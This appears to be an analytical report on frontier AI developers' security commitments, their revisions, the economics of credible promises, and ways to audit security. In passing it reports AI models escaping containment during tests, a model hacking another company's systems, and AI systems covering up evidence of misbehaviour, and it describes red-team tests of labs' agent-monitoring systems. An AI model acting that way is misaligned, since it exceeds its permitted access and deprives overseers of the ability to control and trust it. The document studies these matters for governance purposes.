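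The risk treatment part of the assessment covers safeguards against misuse, theft, and a model copying itself out of the company. The median score for this part was 21 percent. Companies tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders have little to check until the dangerous model already exists. Their plans for keeping control of a misbehaving model were especially thin and often only described research they hoped to do. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

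The scores are for written policies, so a company with excellent security and a vague document would do badly. The standard is also demanding, because nuclear operators have had decades to write their rules and AI companies have had about three years. Several of the documents are now out of date, including Anthropic's, which had the leading score of 34 percent. Microsoft and Anthropic revised their frameworks in February 2026, and Meta and Google DeepMind did so in April.

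### Which insiders does Anthropic promise to stop?

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other company, and its security promises have changed a lot. The first version, in September 2023, set a goal for models at its third safety level, ASL-3. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this goal with a list of attackers to defend against. The list included Anthropic's own employees but already left out states that specifically targeted the company. It was more precise than the original goal, but the new version had no goal of making theft expensive for a determined state.

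In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 had to protect against. Under version 2.2 of its policy, ASL-3 covered only "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request temporary access, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and was out of scope. Anthropic said it would strengthen these protections as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4.

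Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. The timing supports him, but the change was not secret. Zhu records that Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy showing every edit.

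The substance of the change can be defended, because someone whose job is to run the machines that hold the weights is extremely hard to stop, and openly excluding such employees is better than making a promise the company can't keep. But these employees are also the best placed to steal a model, so the standard excluded the most dangerous insiders. RAND's SL3, by contrast, includes insiders and limits how many people may copy the weights, so ASL-3 is less similar to SL3 than its name suggests.

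Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders and some state attackers out of scope, 15 months after the company said it would strengthen its protections against such insiders. It may well have improved those protections since then, but not enough to bring these attackers into scope.

Anthropic's admission that a state could probably steal its best models is consistent with what it has promised. In 2023 it promised the White House a programme to detect insider threats, but a company can have such a programme even if it fails against the company's most skilled employees. The ASL-3 standard had excluded these attackers, and the current policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop any particular attacker by any particular date.

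### The end of the promise to pause

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the pledge to delete a model's weights and pause training if the company couldn't secure the model. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures are now in the second group.

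In its announcement, quoted by Zhu, Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It expected the old commitments would become unworkable at the higher levels and preferred to change the policy before reaching them.

I think this is a serious argument, at least for the highest levels of security.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to withstand the strongest states, was not yet possible. A company that promised to stop development until it reached SL5 might have stopped for years while rivals with worse security carried on, and the most dangerous models would then have belonged to the companies least able to protect them from theft.

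The argument is weaker for the pledge on the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic said it had already met. Keeping that pledge would have required no improvements unless the company's security got worse.

Critics can also point out that a promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until its models need more protection than it has in place. Anthropic kept the promise while it required little, and dropped it as the more demanding levels came closer. The threat of a pause had also given the company a reason to start early on security work that takes a long time, because falling behind would have stopped its research. Stelling and colleagues had warned before the revision that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If every leading company agrees to wait only when it is clearly ahead, none of them has to wait in a close race.

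Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause and explained the withdrawal at length. As far as outsiders can tell, the pledge had not yet required a pause, so Anthropic didn't break it. But for someone who had relied on the pledge, the effect is much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

### Changes that companies didn't point out

Companies have been less open about many smaller revisions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow. For example, changing "will" to "may" would be material, but renumbering a section would not.

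Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn about each change. The account might identify the change and its direction, mention the general subject without saying which way the commitment had moved, or leave it out. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (left out + only partly announced) / all material changes

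lenient rate = left out / all material changes

For eight of the 12 pairs, the company published an account of its revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those pairs, companies left out 118 and only partly announced another 134. The share left out is 30 percent (the lenient rate), or 64 percent if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate). The other four pairs all belonged to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

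Across all 12 pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed, or 75 percent. By the strict measure, they failed to announce 70 percent of these changes properly, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. By the lenient measure, the figures are 33 and 30 percent. So companies leave out both kinds of change about equally often, but they tend to be vaguer when they weaken, remove or move a commitment.

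One example is Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated AI research, the one that calls for roughly SL3 security. The company used to define it as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 removed the number and replaced the years with "historical rates". The threshold also now applies only once a model has been used to cause such an acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that a model could be used that way. Google DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The next revision, in April 2026, was more encouraging, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six.

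Zhu found 29 material changes to security commitments in revisions for which companies published an account of the changes. Companies left out about seven of them and only partly announced about nine more. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 55 percent. That is lower than the 78 percent for governance commitments, but 29 changes are too few to conclude that companies are more open about security.

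### Two promises that left Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had 86 material changes, including 26 additions. Only nine of the previous version's 69 commitments carried over without a material change. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for this one, the largest. Its explanation of the changes was more than 14,000 words long, yet Zhu counted 27 changes that it left out and 31 that it only partly announced.

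The promise to delete weights was not among the 27. Zhu counts it as announced, because Anthropic explained that it was replacing its hardest unilateral commitments as a group. But the passage Zhu quotes doesn't mention deleting weights, and Zhu at first classed the change as only partly announced. Someone who read the explanation would know that Anthropic was loosening some firm promises, but might not realise this was one of them.

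Anthropic dropped a promise about security audits with less notice. In version 2.2, it planned to have its security programme audited and expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat assessments, sampling to see whether controls worked, and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 no longer contains this plan. A separate compliance document says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", which is much less specific, and Anthropic's account of the revision doesn't connect this statement to the dropped plan. For outsiders, this change may matter more than the loss of the deletion promise, because Anthropic might never have had to delete a model, while audits would have produced evidence about its security every year.

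Zhu's figures depend heavily on judgement. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, with help from several of Anthropic's Claude models, and no one else checked the results independently. Re-examining disputed cases reduced the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, so that figure could easily change again. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The counts also give every change the same weight, whether a company drops a promise to pause or reviews its policy once a year instead of twice. Zhu doesn't claim that companies were hiding anything, and people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added.

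### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most recent joint promise on security followed the summer's containment failures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document at the White House, one page of which was signatures. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of the text. Each company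 agreed to four layers of controls:

- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same things.
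- An independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The first layer promises containment, a result that the 2023 and Seoul security pledges left out. However, none of the four layers mentions theft. A company could carry out all four while keeping its weights on a badly protected server, and the document would not require the auditor to look at that server. The layers also set no deadline or audit standard, and they don't require the auditor's findings to be published.

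The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". For now there is no penalty for ignoring the agreement, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

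Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

Some of the companies may not have to change much. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety and security and had worked with an outside evaluator, and its new limits on models' internet access fit the first layer. A company without an internal audit team would have more to do. Stelling and colleagues gave zeros for internal audit, which suggests that such companies were common in 2025.

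Companies continue to make new promises. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for "responsible development" of AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

It's too early to say whether the six companies have kept the September agreement. Outsiders may never learn whether the internal teams, auditors and board committees did their jobs, because the companies didn't promise to publish any of that work. Outsiders are more likely to learn of a broken promise about hacking, because if a signatory's model breaks into another company's systems again, the victim may notice and can make it public without the developer's consent.

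## Why is a security promise hard to believe?

Outsiders may be right to doubt a company's security promise even if its leaders are sincere. The leaders make the promise when they are under little pressure, but they have to keep it when a rival is about to release a better model and every precaution slows them down. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. A commitment is credible if others would notice the company breaking it and the company would lose more than it gained by doing so.

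### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. The buyer can call $16,000 a final offer, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to the buyer, so the seller can believe that the offer is final.

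Schelling argued that an agreement needs a binding promise whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat. He noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege, though it sounds like a burden, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

A developer that announces "SL4 by 2028" can usually rewrite its policy in 2027 and lose only some of its reputation. Schelling thought staking one's reputation could be a powerful commitment, but only if the public can see both the promise and the outcome. In 1950, for example, the American agency in charge of the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it hadn't set the baseline amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of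 its computing power had much the same weakness.

The credibility of a promise also depends on who can release the company from it. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the other party to the bet to cancel it. A developer that promises security only to its investors has a similar problem, because the investors may want an early release as much as the managers do.

### When the promise falls due

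*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning government can fail to keep a sensible promise. In one of its examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it would like people to believe that it will never build levees there. If they believed it, they would live elsewhere and nobody would need the levees. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. This can happen even if the policymakers aren't "stupid or evil", because they are doing what is best at each moment.

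Suppose a developer promises in January not to release its next model until the weights have SL3 protection. Because of this promise, security specialists take jobs there, a government agency signs a contract, and legislators turn to other matters. In October the model is ready, but the protection is three months behind schedule and a rival plans a release in two weeks. The company already has the staff and the contract, so keeping the promise now seems to have mostly disadvantages. Leaders who consider only the choices open to them in October will probably release the model.

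Outsiders who foresee this in January will discount the promise from the start. This hurts an honest company too, because it can't get the staff or the contract with a promise nobody believes. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example wants what the public wants and still ends up building the levees. A developer is in a worse position because it also has profits to consider.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that any departure from them is obvious, and suggested making the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new economic rules take effect only after two years. A developer could promise that any weakening of its safety framework will take effect only after six months, while improvements could still take effect immediately. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before releasing its first model under that standard,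 and a six-month delay would have made the change useless for that release. The drawback is that a company would be stuck for six months with a rule that had turned out to be a mistake.

### What outsiders can't see

A customer can test an AI model in an afternoon and compare its price with a rival's, but can't see how many people are able to copy its weights. Two companies might describe their security in identical words while one spends ten times as much on it as the other, and customers wouldn't know which one to reward for being more careful.

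A careful company could try to prove that its security is good by publishing the details, but a network map or a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a thief. A careless company can give the same reason for not publishing them.

Theft may also leave no visible trace. Schelling's examples of promises that are hard to check include an employee's agreement not to steal from inventory. A shopkeeper can count the stock, but someone who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep quiet so that it could steal the next one.

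A company with no known breaches may have had breaches that nobody knows about. Suppose half of all developers have good security and a 5 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, while the other half have poor security and a 40 percent chance. If every theft became public, a year without one would raise the probability that a given company has good security from 50 to about 61 percent. If only a tenth of thefts became public, it would raise the probability to just 51 percent, and five such years in a row would raise it to about 54 percent.

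Schelling proposed dealing with hidden conduct by basing the bargain on something observable, even if that isn't what anyone really wants. For example, an employer who can't measure a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. A developer could likewise promise that no more than 20 people will be able to copy its weights, and let someone count them. It might then neglect aspects of security that nobody checks, but outsiders would have one definite fact to rely on.

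### A race between two companies

Competition adds to the problem, as a simple game shows. Two companies have each promised good security. Each can keep its promise or skimp, which saves money and lets it release its model sooner. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the companies, leaving out any harm to the public.

| | Company B secures | Company B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A secures** | 3 for each | 1 for A, 4 for B |
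| **Company A skimps** | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for each |

If developer B secures its models, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by skimping on security. If B skimps, A gets 1 by securing its models and 2 by skimping. So A gains 1 by skimping whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore skimp and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling analysed a game of this kind and concluded that if the two sides must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

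Now add a probability p that someone detects the skimping, and a penalty F for it. Skimping is worth 4 − pF if the rival secures, compared with 3 for securing. If the rival skimps, it is worth 2 − pF, compared with 1. In both cases, the company does better by keeping its promise only if:

pF > 1

If p is 25 percent, F must be greater than 4, which is more than the best outcome in the game is worth. If p is 50 percent, a penalty just above 2 is enough. Checking raises p, and enforcement raises F. The expected penalty is p times F, so it is zero if nobody can detect the offence or if the company loses nothing by failing an audit. Neither checking nor enforcement can therefore completely replace the other.

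In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a similar test for accountability, which requires that others be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, including rules for medical devices and for sentencing software, and calls frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six.

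The condition becomes harder to meet as a race gets closer. If skimping gains a company 3 instead of 1, pF must exceed 3, so at p = 25 percent the penalty must exceed 12. A penalty that works in a quiet year may fail in the weeks before a big release. False accusations also weaken the incentive. If an honest company is penalized by mistake with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With p at 25 percent and q at 5 percent, F must exceed 5.

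### Don't developers want to protect their own secrets?

Someone more optimistic about companies could dispute the payoffs assumed in the game. A developer spends a lot of money on its models and doesn't want a competitor to get them for free. If skimping also raised the company's own expected losses from theft by 2, skimping would be worth 2 instead of 4 when the rival secures, and 0 instead of 2 when the rival skimps. Securing would then be the better choice in both cases, so the company would do it even without a promise.

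Customers and investors may add to this incentive. A bank that sends confidential documents to a model might leave after a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to sell shares to the public. News of a stolen model shortly before the sale would surely complicate those plans more than extra security would, though AsiaOne noted that extra security could complicate them too.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can improve companies' conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

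This account comes from someone whose company benefits from it, but it's plausible, because security specialists know what to ask in an interview and talk to friends at other companies. The effect is probably strongest for practices that recruits can find out about before joining, so a company that quietly stopped checking its access logs might not lose any applicants.

Private incentives are probably enough for much of the ordinary security that keeps out criminals, but they are weaker against spies. Customers can't punish a theft they never hear about, and an intelligence service that uses a stolen model for its own purposes may not take any business from the developer. The developer also has less reason to protect an old model once it has a better one to sell, even if the old one is still dangerous. And it has little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on other people.

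### Speed and security at OpenAI

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the race already outweighs the incentives for security. In a post quoted by AsiaOne, DePue wrote that AI leaders can't give up speed for security, and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure "even from our greatest national adversaries". OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann answered employees' complaints by pointing to the company's heavy investment in security. Widmann also called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and described protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance".

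Both could be right, because a company can spend a lot on security and still choose speed whenever the two conflict. To answer DePue, OpenAI would have to point to times when it slowed down. It can point to the training pauses and the transfer of engineers to security work, so DePue's "can't" is too strong.

But all of this happened after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In the game's terms, p had risen to nearly 1 and F was growing. The executives' earlier reply to the two employees who warned about monitoring fits DePue's view better. OpenAI's leaders seem able to slow down when the downside of not doing so is obvious, which is roughly what the game predicts.

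### "We will if our rivals do"

A company that fears losing the race can make its promise conditional on what its rivals do. In the game, this protects it from the worst outcome, in which it secures its models alone and gets 1. If each company could see the other's choice and respond immediately, skimping would only lead the rival to skimp too, leaving both with 2. Each would then prefer to secure its models and get 3.

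If A can't always see what B is doing, B may still be tempted. Let q now be the probability that A notices B skimping. If A notices, it skimps as well and B gets 2. If it doesn't, B gets 4. On average, B gets:

2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

This is less than 3 only if q is above 50 percent, which is the same condition as before, with A's response serving as a penalty of 2. A rival might well notice a delayed release, but it probably has much less than a 50 percent chance of noticing that a competitor has relaxed its rules on who can copy the weights. Conditional promises therefore need to cover conduct that rivals, or someone they trust, can observe.

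They are also an odd way to enforce security. A punishes B by weakening its own protection, which gives thieves two easy targets instead of one. If A was mistaken about B, both companies end up insecure for no reason.

A company can also use a conditional promise as an excuse for not acting. If two companies each promise to act when the other does, and neither acts, both have kept their word. A promise that depends on verification requires nothing until someone finds a way to verify compliance.

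### The calls for a slower pace

In 2026, companies and their staff began to make conditional promises and proposals of this kind about the speed of AI development. In June, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems for checking existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the reasons for the condition. A company that paused alone would mostly change who is in the lead. When an open letter in 2023 asked every developer to pause for six months, none did, and none could be confident that the others would follow.

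In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support work on tools for setting the pace together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

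OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the warning less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model. The warning may still be sincere, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma can want to escape it and still make the selfish choice in the meantime. But outsiders would see the same behaviour from someone who was only pretending to want a way out.

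Some critics suspect that AI developers don't mean what they say. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said of Anthropic's June proposal that the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that Anthropic warns of disaster and then races ahead.

Outsiders can judge such a promise by what the company does before its condition is met. Anthropic said in June that it would help build verification systems, including ways to stop a rival from using a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", according to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first without waiting for anyone else. That step was to give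 outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company keeps its commitments. The evaluators had started work by November.

This is some evidence against Marcus's view, because it makes Anthropic easier to catch if it breaks a promise. It raises p but does little about F, and it doesn't oblige the company to slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed Amodei's call, but a developer gives up little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else.

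Waiting for rivals is also harder to justify for security than for a pause. A company that pauses alone may achieve little, but one that protects its weights alone still makes its model harder to steal. Only the most expensive measures, especially long delays, need to depend on what rivals do, so a company that makes its whole security programme conditional on them is asking for more protection from competition than it needs.

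For the expensive measures, companies could follow Schelling's advice and divide a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give $1 million to charity provided the other does, whoever pays first risks being cheated. They can limit that risk to one instalment by taking turns giving small amounts. Two developers could begin by letting the same evaluator count the people who can copy their weights, then adopt the same limit on data leaving their systems, and only later agree to delay a release.

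American competition law may get in the way of the last step. Felstead warns that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to stop developing or releasing products as illegal, whatever its purpose. The features that make such an agreement believable, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also help prove that it exists. A shared minimum standard for security seems less risky because it doesn't by itself limit what anyone sells. But a joint promise to hold back every model that falls short of the standard might look more like an illegal agreement.

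Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at specified points would largely remove this problem, though it would bind only companies within its jurisdiction. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's idea of a verified pause across several countries as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Even domestic legislation looks difficult for now. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on the pace of development, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

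## How can outsiders check security without weakening it?

A company has little to fear from breaking a security promise unless someone is likely to notice, but the people best placed to notice need information that would also help a thief. The company can safely publish a general statement that it takes security seriously, but only because such a statement contains almost no information.

The most useful public evidence gives an attacker little help and is hard for a careless company to produce. One example is the number of people who can copy the weights. An attacker who learns that the number is 17 still has to identify those people and get past the other defences, but a company where 900 people can copy the weights can't truthfully report such a low number. Wang and colleagues thought that companies could probably disclose more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation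 or security. They also wanted each commitment to specify in advance what evidence would show that the company had kept it. Otherwise, the company can later pick whatever evidence looks best.

Companies also have commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. The reason matters because a company can often describe a flaw safely once it has repaired it, but a training method may be valuable to rivals for years.

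### Three tiers of disclosure

One way to deal with this is tiered disclosure, in which fewer people see the more sensitive evidence. Here is how it might work for a rule on who can copy the weights, with invented figures:

| Who sees it | What the developer shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Conclusions, counts and the auditor's name | 17 people can copy the weights, and the auditor found two breaches of the rule this year |
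| A government agency or vetted auditor | A confidential report on each control, including failures | Which teams the 17 people work in, how the breaches happened and when the company fixed the cause |
| Auditors on site | Live systems, original records and staff | The current list of permissions, read directly from the system |

The people who see the confidential evidence must be free to say publicly that the summary is misleading. Otherwise, a company could show its auditor a bad result and publish a good one. They should also be able to disclose that the company removed something from their report, and whether their conclusions depended on it.

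Even then, the public has to trust the auditor's judgement instead of examining the evidence. Tiered disclosure therefore works only if the auditor is competent and independent, and uses methods that could find a problem.

### What a general certificate shows

Many software companies already use a form of tiered disclosure. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read either type. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an accredited body checks that the company has a system for finding and addressing its risks. It then issues a certificate that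 normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

Security certificates from auditors are good evidence of routine competence. An auditor might check whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave, or whether someone approves changes to important systems. Attackers often exploit failures of this kind, so a developer without such a certificate should have a good explanation.

Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 27001 certificate shows which attackers a developer could stop. The developer also decides which systems the examination covers, so it could get a certificate for the service it sells to customers while leaving out the research computers that hold its newest model. Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope first.

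The company normally chooses and pays the examiner, who has an incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again. Professional rules and accreditation limit this leniency, but they don't stop the company from choosing a narrow scope for the examination.

### An audit against a named level

An auditor could instead check every item on RAND's list for SL3, including whether more than 20 people can make full copies of the weights and whether, in the past six months, the company has rescreened everyone with access. The result would be more informative than a certificate because SL3 refers to particular attackers, criminal syndicates and insiders. The September 2026 White House commitment provides for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify a security level, so two signatories could pass audits of very different difficulty.

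Such an audit still depends on judgement, because a company may replace a listed measure with one it considers just as good. For example, SL4 requires the limit on outgoing data to be in hardware, while Anthropic's is in the network. One auditor might accept the substitute and another reject it, so the public summary should at least give the number of substitutions. It should also make clear whether the level applies to every copy of every model, and whether it covers algorithmic insights as well as weights.

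An audit also covers only the company's security at the time of the visit. Staff who know the date can delete forgotten copies and withdraw unnecessary permissions the week before. Unannounced visits and checks of records from the preceding months make this harder.

Who hires the auditor depends on whether government or industry leads the scheme. Mitch and colleagues outline a regime in which a government body inspects developers in person and arranges independent government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). In their industry-led alternative, a third party audits the developer, a committee reviews the result, and a public registry lists the certified companies. They expect the industry version to have weaker standards, because companies can refuse to join if the requirements are too strict.

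If the developer pays the auditor directly, it can hire a more forgiving one next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, has an appendix on the risks of this "auditee pays" arrangement and the alternatives to it. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. A less drastic option is to have the developer pay but let someone outside management choose the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it hadn't done so by the August 2026 report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

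### What ten failed attacks prove

In an attack exercise, the company lets testers try to break in. If they succeed, they prove that a route exists and show the company what to repair. METR has run two similar exercises on the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week test of part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, reported in March 2026, and a three-week test at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, reported in October. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities.

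A failed attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose that each attempt has the same unknown probability p of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failed attempts in a row rule out a true success rate above about 26 percent, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate could still be 10 or 20 percent.

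| Independent attempts, all failed | Success rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 14 | Above about 19% |
| 59 | Above about 5% |
| 299 | Above about 1% |

An attacker who succeeds 26 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. So a company could pass ten tests and still be likely to lose its weights to an attacker who keeps trying.

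The attempts are also rarely independent. A team that tries the same trick on ten servers learns little more than it would from trying it on one. If ten attempts use only two distinct approaches, they count as two attempts, and two failures rule out only success rates above 78 percent.

The calculation also applies only to attackers who are no better than the testers, and no hired team can match a leading state's intelligence service. More attempts by the same team would make the estimate more precise, but it still would not apply to such a service.

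The company usually hires the testers and tells them which systems are off limits. It may also decide which results to publish. If it hires five firms separately, and each has an even chance of breaking in, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will fail to break in. The company could then publish only the failed attempts. To prevent this, it could tell its auditor about every test before the test begins, and publish the number of tests along with the results.

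Testers can learn more from an exercise by recording how far they got and how soon the company noticed them. If they stole an employee's login, reached the machines next to those storing the weights and stayed there for nine days before anyone noticed, reporting only that the attack failed would leave out most of what matters. The company can immediately publish how long the testers went unnoticed, and keep their route confidential until it has blocked that route.

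### Evidence from logs

Audits and attack exercises happen occasionally, but computers can record activity continuously. An access log can show who read the weights, from which machine, and whether someone approved it. An auditor who receives a daily count of full copies of the weights can notice a change within a day instead of at the next annual visit.

Some technical evidence helps an auditor check security while revealing very little else. If a secure installation has only one connection to the outside, an auditor can measure how much data leaves through it without reading any of the data. A company can also give the auditor a fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. If someone later changes an entry, the log will no longer match its fingerprint. This lets the company keep the log private until there is a reason to inspect it. However, a fingerprint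 can't show whether the original entries were true.

Logs help only with activity that passes through them, and only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's 2026 search for escaped models missed some of the relevant transcripts. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January.

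Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it depends on an Anthropic model's judgement of other Anthropic models. The fourth incident was discovered because an outsider was going to see the records, so preparing for an outside check can expose problems before the checker finds any.

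The developer usually pays for and runs the logging, so it could leave a system out of the logs. An auditor should therefore compare them with records from another source, such as the bill for computing time. METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems themselves are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the tools they use to observe these systems as critical security infrastructure.

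### What staff can add

Employees often know about problems that don't appear in any log. An engineer may mention a password that everybody shares because the official system is slow, or a manager who routinely approves requests without reading them.

Interviews can also check whether people understand the documents they sign. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that with time pressure and AI-generated documents, a well-argued safety case may no longer show that anyone understands it. They propose testing whether a decision-maker can explain the argument, challenge it, reason with it, use it to make predictions and revise it. For example, an auditor could ask a security chief what would happen if the first layer of protection failed. Someone who had signed the document without understanding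 it might struggle to answer. Barrett and colleagues showed that such tests can be devised, but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

Staff can be wrong, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but someone who relied on the polls alone might have greatly overestimated the company's progress. Employees' impressions of their company's security may be just as unreliable.

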